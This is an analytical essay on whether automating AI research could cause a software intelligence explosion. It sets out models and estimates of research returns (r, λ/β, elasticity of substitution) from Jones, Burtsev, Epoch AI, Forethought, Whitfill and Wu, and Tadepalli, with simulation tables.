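The three scenarios are a closer match for r than the reactor's k is. In the combustion scenario, which Yudkowsky attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, the world economy grows exponentially at a higher rate than before, much as a loop with r close to 1 would. The explosion scenario corresponds to r well above 1 with short rounds.

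Yudkowsky also worked through a feedback loop in computer hardware, similar to Solomonoff's, in which each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 18 months, speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In Jones's terms this is λ = 1 and β = 0, because faster thinking speeds up everything and doublings never get harder. Yudkowsky did not trust the numbers but thought the direction was right. He argued that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have improved chips exponentially, as they did.

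That argument works only if the engineers' effort stayed constant. If effort grows, Jones's equation produces exponential progress even when r is below 1, so the history of chips is compatible with either outcome. The value of r depends on how fast computing power grew relative to effort, and Yudkowsky compares the two elsewhere in the same paper. Intel's research investment rose exponentially, but computing power doubled faster than the investment did, which puts r for chips above 1.

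### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev reaches the threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement as it passes around the loop. Epidemiologists ask the same about an infection, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case on average. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that remains after review, testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

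Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a gain is a percentage improvement. χa and σ then correspond to λ and β in Jones's equation, so R equals r and the two conditions have the same threshold. Separating χ from a shows how easily a loop near the threshold can fall below it. If the potential effect is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, R is 1.2 when nothing is lost, but 0.96 if a fifth of the effect is lost in review and testing.

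Burtsev's model includes the delay before a gain improves research. If R is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but by at most a factor of R per cycle, even with unlimited research capacity. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. A shorter cycle or a higher R would reduce this time.

Burtsev also assumes that σ rises as capability approaches the limit of a research approach, so R eventually falls back below 1. Burtsev simulated AI progress with different strengths of feedback. Without feedback, the simulated AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means broad competence across tasks, after 24 years and artificial superintelligence (ASI) after 96 years.

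| Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| no feedback | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 74 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to cover different kinds of growth, and no data yet determine their values. In the simulations, even a loop whose R never exceeds 0.18, far below the threshold, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, although its gains shrink with every cycle.

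Whether a loop meets the threshold also depends on where one draws its boundary. AI companies learn from one another's publications, tools and staff, so an improvement at one company can return to it through another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each passes on gains to the other with a strength of 0.3. Together they have an R of 1.1. Each company would correctly conclude from its internal data that its own loop was not amplifying, even though their combined loop was.

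## What estimates of the return on research show

Researchers test whether r is above 1 by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. Most estimates for software are above 1, but the estimate with the best data is slightly below 1, and nearly all the uncertainty ranges include 1.

### How researchers estimate r

Estimating r requires data on efficiency and research effort over the same years. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and effort by 20%, r is 1.5. This works when both have grown exponentially for a long time. Otherwise it can mislead, because it attributes all progress to growth in effort. A constant workforce also makes progress, but its effort growth is zero, so the method would give an infinite r.

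A more careful method fits Jones's equation to the data by finding the values of λ and β that best reproduce how efficiency changed over time. This takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and many more if the data are noisy. Effort and efficiency must also have moved somewhat independently. If both rose exponentially, the data determine the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately, so we can't tell from them how quickly a loop would speed up or slow down.

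Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied these methods to five kinds of software and to the US economy.

### The chess engine Stockfish

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo rating points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into the extra computing power that would have produced them, counting about 99 points as one doubling of efficiency. They have 255 measurements of efficiency, and they measure effort by the number of tests that developers run each day on proposed changes.

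Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the equation gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ because Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in testing could sustain. With an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing supports only about 19% annual growth in efficiency in the long run.

The estimate for chess engines is just over one standard error below 1, so the true value could be above 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other software and treats it as weak evidence against a runaway loop, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

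Even this record has problems. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network, and the fitted model rarely produces jumps of that size. Developers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, which would distort the measured effect of testing. And the number of tests reflects computing power as well as human work.

### Four other kinds of software

For the other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The table includes SAT solvers, which determine whether logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources under fixed constraints. The doubling times for the number of authors are calculated from the paper's growth ratios.

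| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

With only one growth rate per field, the equation has more unknowns than data. Erdil and colleagues therefore began with a very broad prior, a range of values considered plausible before looking at the data, and updated it on that growth rate. In the prior, r was equally likely to be above or below 1, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The update narrowed this interval a great deal, but one growth rate is not enough to test whether Jones's equation describes the field at all.

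The highest estimate also has some of the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time comes from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and a study's conclusion that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware. The estimate's interval is entirely above 1, although Epoch AI calls none of the four results statistically significant in its summary.

None of the four is a language model, but Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI found r to be at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

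### Why falling research productivity is compatible with r above 1

The best-known evidence on r outside software points to a much lower value. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of research effort, had been falling both in the US economy as a whole and in individual technologies such as semiconductors.

Erdil and colleagues summarise these data as showing that US productivity grew by 1.4% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.2% a year. Bloom and co-authors assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β at 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity requires almost nine times as much research effort as the one before. Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data and estimated r at about 0.25.

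Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but a loop slows down only if β is also larger than λ. Productivity can fall a long way while β stays below λ, and computer chips are an example. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns that both estimates may be too high. If r is 5, λ is 1 and chip efficiency doubles every two years for 40 years, efficiency doubles 20 times and research effort has to double four times. The same percentage growth then takes 16 times as much effort, which means research productivity has fallen by 94%.

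Over the same 40 years, efficiency has risen about a million-fold. If the chips had supplied the labour, research effort would also have risen about a million-fold, far more than the 16-fold rise that kept progress steady.

The low estimate for the whole economy is uncertain. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues count 67 years of data as about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not reject the possibility that research effort had no effect on productivity. The estimate of 0.32 is reliable only if one already assumes that this measure of effort drives growth. Erdil and colleagues also cite critics who argued that the findings change under other reasonable measures of effort, especially for semiconductors.

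### Eth and Davidson's adjustments for AI research

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4, which they consider the most relevant to advanced AI. As a rough check, they compare the median rate of improvement in algorithms across computer science, 28% a year on large problems, with the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. This would put r at about 4, which they advise taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

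They then raise their estimate of r to account for two kinds of progress that training efficiency leaves out. Post-training improvements and techniques that let a model think faster multiply the gains from better training, and could as much as double r. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess after both adjustments is that r is between 1 and 4.

These figures come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop on fixed hardware. The added computing power allowed researchers to run more experiments. It may also have made new, easy discoveries available at each larger scale, because nobody had designed algorithms for systems that large before.

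They see several ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find errors before an experiment starts and stop it once the important results are in.

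Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, puts a number on each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Change | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
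| No new discoveries from larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments almost triple the estimate and the downward ones then cut the result by 70%, so the final figure depends on large corrections that nearly cancel. The evidence for these corrections is uneven. The doubling for capability is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of the doubling time for image-recognition efficiency, 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis and 16 months in an OpenAI study that held performance fixed. The factors of 1.45 and 0.75 are judgments.

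As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r by counting only improvements in how efficiently AI systems run, leaving out gains in capability. They get between 1 and 2 and conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But this calculation omits both adjustments for fixed hardware, which would lower the range to between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate to simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research while computing power stays fixed. Their r counts only the contribution of labour, so it equals λ/β multiplied by labour's share of the research input, which they assume is one half. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

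Each simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Labour-only r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Percentage rise in the pace of progress from 1% more labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would become about 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they considered each source of the speed-up separately. A simple economic model gave a speed-up of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

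In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, r drops below 1 after about two of the eleven orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress then slows.

The outcomes are compared with overall AI progress between 2020 and 2024, assuming that software supplied half of it. Matching three years of that progress through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at the 2020–2024 rate.

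| AI progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The one-year probabilities depend mainly on the assumed initial speed-up. If software progress kept its initial pace, fitting three years of AI progress into one would require a sixfold speed-up, and the chosen range makes a speed-up at least that large 60% likely. Fitting ten years into one would require a 20-fold speed-up, which is 17% likely. These probabilities almost match the simulated results, even though they leave out acceleration. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month probabilities, which a constant pace would lower to 21% for three years of progress and zero for ten.

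Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60%. This figure follows from the range they chose for r, so it summarises their judgment without adding evidence. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of the distance from 0.4 to 3.6 is above 1.

In a version where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. That version starts earlier, with a higher median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement. All the simulations assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review, but they also make the conservative assumption that computing power stops growing. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

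### What counts as research effort

Every estimate of r depends on who counts as a researcher. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors whose papers dealt with both computer vision and deep learning. A narrow group in a new field grows quickly because it starts small, which lowers the estimate of r. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably grow more slowly and raise the estimate. Neither count would include ideas borrowed from other fields or the work of company researchers who do not publish.

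Leaving out the computing power used for experiments has a more predictable effect. If experiments drove part of past progress, a count of researchers gives people too much credit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite estimates that the training efficiency of language models rose about 2.8-fold a year, or 1.5 doublings, and that the computing power used to train notable models rose about fourfold, or two doublings. Suppose that experiments used computing power that grew equally fast, and that the number of researchers doubled each year. Then r depends on what counts as effort:

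- If only researchers count, effort doubles once a year and r is 1.5.
- If researchers and computing power contribute equally, effort doubles 1.5 times a year and r is 1.
- If computing power then stops growing, only the labour half of the input can respond to better AI, and the labour-only r is 0.5.

In this example, allowing for experiments cuts the estimate by two thirds, but Davidson and Houlden cut theirs by only a quarter. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as frontier training runs, and that researchers have not been able to run more of these experiments because training runs kept growing. A two-thirds cut would put their median r between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on whether their separate adjustment for hardware scale already covers part of the same effect.

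### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The efficiency series is also less reliable than it looks. According to an influential estimate, better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern improvements from a small language model, separately and together, and measuring how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Even with generous estimates from the literature for the improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

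They then compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and they extrapolate it to several hundred-fold at the computing budgets of 2023. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain they could reconstruct.

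The calculated value of r therefore depends on which efficiency gain is used. If the 22,000-fold figure implied an r of 1.5, then for the same growth in effort, the reconstructed total would imply 1.2, and the 20-fold gain considered possible for very small training runs would imply 0.45.

Estimates of r also depend on the baseline used to measure efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice that of standard transformers, so the growth rate against that second baseline is zero. Calculating r by simple division would therefore give a positive value with the first baseline and zero with the second, even though the systems and research are the same.

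The result supports the suspicion that some of the apparent progress in algorithms was really growth in computing power, which would make r on fixed hardware lower than the historical figures. But it does not mean that 88% of progress would disappear on fixed hardware. A laboratory that already had a 2023 computing budget would have received the whole benefit of switching to transformers at once, and would miss only the further benefit of moving to larger budgets.

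The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reasoning models and other advances since 2023, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with transformers.

### How much the remaining uncertainty matters

Median estimates of r for software range from 0.8 to 3.5, and the 90% intervals extend from 0.2 to 6.9. After adjusting for AI research on fixed hardware, Davidson and Houlden still allow a ninefold range, from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what that range implies under their median assumptions, including that efficiency initially doubles every 11 days. To isolate the effect of r, it leaves out the limits on software and keeps each value of r constant.

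| Labour-only r | Exponent p | Rise in efficiency after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 53-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 65,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 10 million-fold |
| 3.6 | 1.22 | infinite after 2.5 months |

Longer records of the same kind would help only a little, because researchers, computing power and efficiency have all grown together. Controlled experiments could separate them. A laboratory could randomly assign different computing budgets to comparable research teams and compare the improvements they find. This would show how much progress depends on experiments and avoid the problem that promising projects attract more resources. Other experiments could vary training data and algorithms separately, or test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

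Few organisations could afford the large-scale tests, because confirming that an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run. Experiments with human teams would also measure r only under present conditions, so forecasters would still have to assume that r stays the same after AI takes over the research.

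## How scarce compute and unautomated tasks weaken the loop

The condition that λ must exceed β treats research labour as the only input to progress. AI research also needs compute for experiments and human work on tasks that aren't yet automated. If either stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, each extra unit of AI labour may add less than the one before, and a loop that would otherwise accelerate can slow down.

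### Combining labour with experiment compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. The combined research input is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and F takes the place of L in Jones's equation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other (it is unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent.

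When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = √(K·L), and each input takes a fixed share of spending whatever its price. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding labour cannot raise F above a certain ceiling. The table holds compute fixed and multiplies labour.

| σ | Relationship | F when labour rises 100-fold | F when labour rises a million-fold | Ceiling on F |
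|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | substitutes | 35 | 320,000 | none |
| 1 | fixed shares | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | weak complements | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.7 | complements | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | strong complements | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Duplicated work shrinks these gains further. With λ at 0.6, a hundredfold rise in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 8.5 in the first row, 4 with fixed shares and 2.2 when σ is 0.7.

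Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for a loop on fixed hardware to explode in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ equals 1, λ multiplied by labour's share must exceed β. Davidson and Houlden assumed this case in their simulations, with a share of one half. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a team of human researchers of constant size could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

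### Opposite answers from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations covering OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do, which let them infer the elasticity from how the mix responded to prices. For example, if a company quadruples its compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, σ is 2.

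Their first specification uses raw compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the company's largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

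The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Over the decade, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of research spending fell. A cheaper input takes a larger share of spending only if it is a substitute. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. If the price of compute halves and a frontier run needs eight times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much. Companies therefore spent a growing share on frontier experiments even as these became more expensive relative to researchers, as they would if the two were complements.

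Neither result is solid. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's very close fit to the data is partly automatic.

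Most of their checks preserve the contrast. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. From 2020 onward they are 1.49 and −0.77, with wider errors. However, calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just low enough to make the inputs complements. With equal weights, that would cap research input at around 300 times its starting level, a far less restrictive limit than the second specification implies.

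### The case that experiments would stall the loop

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input, but they think it probably isn't. Among the kinds of software that Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they concede that it doesn't show whether labour could replace experiments.

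They use estimates from other industries for the missing elasticity. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which they say would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed from the CES formula. At the start, with equal weights, a 1% rise in labour raises F by 0.5%, so acceleration requires λ/β to be above 2. When labour has risen tenfold and σ is 0.7, another 1% rise in labour raises F by only 0.27%, so λ/β has to be above 3.7. After a hundredfold rise, it has to be above 8.2.

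Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply a λ/β of 2.4. At that value and a σ of 0.7, the loop stops accelerating once labour has slightly more than doubled. Even with a σ of 0.83, it stops accelerating once labour has risen fivefold. Progress would continue after that and could still be faster than today's, but its percentage growth rate would fall.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and recently with language models, and that science has not sped up dramatically. They call all this evidence low-quality and do not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research. They conclude that, without better data, people should start by assuming that a software-only explosion is unlikely.

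The manufacturing figure is the weakest part of this argument. Factory workers and machines may have little in common with researchers and experiments, and the result is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, raising σ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 5 to about 500.

### Whether better researchers need less compute

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

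The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers of the same quality. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Better researchers can learn more from the same compute, which has no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

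The most important part of the reply is that the scarce input is experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on systems of a given capability. Both inputs then double, so F doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β.

Higher efficiency could increase experiments by less than it increases labour. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency increases the number of useful experiments by ε percent, with ε below 1. If labour and experiments are complements, experiments eventually limit the rate of progress, and acceleration requires λ·ε to exceed β. With λ/β at 2.4, ε must be above 0.42. At ε = 0, the loop cannot accelerate unless ideas get easier to find.

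Someone who thinks only near-frontier experiments matter will set ε to zero. Better algorithms make the largest training run and the experiments more productive in the same proportion, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can run no more experiments than before at, say, a hundredth of the frontier scale. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, but algorithms have kept improving.

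That answer counts against strict complementarity, since progress should have slowed if near-frontier experiments set its pace. It is less persuasive if much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from running them at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The number of researchers was also growing quickly, and moderate complementarity would let them make up part of the loss.

Whitfill and Wu's model allows for learning from small experiments. A company that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of frontier size can run a thousand times as many. As long as that factor is constant, it changes neither their estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. Extrapolation would make an explosion more likely only if AI researchers became steadily better at it than people are.

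The economic estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought also works out the top speeds they imply, which run from about twice to 100 times the current pace, given unlimited AI researchers of unlimited ability on today's compute. Davidson finds a top speed below 10 times implausible and doubts any below 30, which leads to a best guess for σ between 0.83 and 1. These judgments are informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a lower top speed.

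Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of σ matters little at first and a great deal later. A thousandfold rise in labour multiplies F by 10 if σ is 0.83 and by 32 if σ is 1, while a 100,000-fold rise multiplies it by 20 and 316 respectively. This is why Davidson expects compute to interfere mainly in the late stages of an explosion. These figures compare the speed of progress. By the stricter test of whether progress is still accelerating, a σ of 0.83 already matters after the fivefold rise calculated above, unless experiments also become more efficient.

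Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. That range overlaps with what Erdil and Barnett mean by "unlikely", and Davidson is unsure whether he disagrees with them about the outcome. In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider a longer list of factors that could make an acceleration stall, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, and abilities that turn out to be useful only for research. They do not find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

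### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can also become the scarce input. If research requires many tasks and each is necessary, the ones AI cannot do will limit the pace of research once AI has sped up the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of an economy's costs.

Tadepalli models AI research as a range of tasks that combine with an elasticity σ below 1. AI can do a share α of them, and people concentrate on the others. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed

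L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now human labour alone. If σ is zero, AI that does 90% of tasks lets people put ten times as much work into the remaining 10%, so research effort can rise at most tenfold. With σ at 0.61, the main value in the paper, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly compensates for scarce work on the others, and the ceiling is higher. The next table uses that value and shows research effort relative to human researchers working alone.

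| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 times human labour | AI labour 10,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

In the first row, a hundred times more AI labour adds almost nothing to total effort, because people are the constraint. In the first column of results, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% increases total effort by less than half, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Once AI can do 99% of tasks, total effort equals human and AI labour combined, and only more AI labour can raise it.

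### Tadepalli's two conditions

An explosion in this model therefore requires progress in both capability and efficiency. Capability means the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency means how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks, so it concerns the computing used to run AI systems, not to train them. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency. The model holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed.

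Tadepalli derives a return on research for each kind. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, much like r in earlier models. The capability return is the number of times the human-labour ceiling doubles for the same doubling of effort. Growth is super-exponential, and reaches infinity in finite time, if and only if both returns are above 1. In the long run the smaller return determines how fast progress accelerates, so a high return of one kind cannot make up for a low return of the other.

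The return for efficiency is simpler to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at frontier companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by that of the second gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to track, because no public record shows which research tasks AI has taken over. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated each for automation, but it published only the totals. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5, as a first attempt at a measure that could be tracked over time.

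Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If AI can do every task up to that length and none beyond it, the share of research work it automates depends on how research hours are divided between short and long tasks. METR's task suite suggests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Excluding the 54% of horizon growth that came from larger training runs, the capability return is 3.45.

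Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times, from ranges meant to span the published evidence, to see how much uncertainty in the data could change the result.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of a chosen set of ranges that lies above both thresholds, and Tadepalli warns against mistaking it for the probability that an explosion will happen. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws.

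The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The estimate of that growth rate is a weighted average of very different numbers. Half the weight goes to the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This series shows a 3.2-fold gain each year but covers only a few openly available models over a short period. The other half goes to three measures of training efficiency. One of these counts only gains that don't depend on scale, and it shows a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. The GPQA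 series alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36, while the scale-independent measure alone would give 0.1.

The capability return of 3.45 is uncertain. The spread of long tasks is estimated from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. Using every task above one hour instead lowers the return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that plentiful work on one task cannot make up for scarce work on another, has about the same effect. Making both changes lowers the return to 0.5.

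The model omits experiment compute, the subject of the dispute between Epoch AI and Forethought. Tadepalli notes that counting it as a research input would raise the growth of inputs from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. The central estimate of the efficiency return would then fall below the threshold, to 0.8. This adjustment uses historical growth and does not estimate σ between labour and experiments.

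Two omissions work in the opposite direction. If AI became better than any person at judging what to research, the model would count only the cost saving on that task. It also cannot describe research that AI does entirely alone, which would remove the human ceiling.

### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes the software loop from two others. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. If AI progress speeds up the supply of hardware, hardware becomes part of the loop and can help make growth super-exponential.

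Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in each sector can make research in others more productive. They identify two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback runs between research sectors. For example, better software helps design better chips, which then run more software research. Economic feedback runs through income, as higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

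Two sectors may accelerate together even if neither could sustain acceleration alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each link has a strength, and a strength of 1 means that a 1% improvement at one end brings in just enough research to offset the extra difficulty of a 1% improvement at the other. Suppose software's effect on itself has a strength of 0.7 and hardware's effect on itself 0.4. These fall short of 1 by 0.3 and 0.6, so neither sector could sustain acceleration alone. Acceleration is still possible if the strength of the link from software to hardware, multiplied by the strength of the link back, exceeds the product of the two shortfalls, which is 0.18. Two links of 0.5 would be enough, since their product is 0.25, but two links of 0.4 would give only 0.16.

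If software's own strength were 0.95, links of 0.21 each would be enough, because software alone would fall only slightly short of the threshold. Modest automation elsewhere can therefore push a nearly self-sustaining software loop past it.

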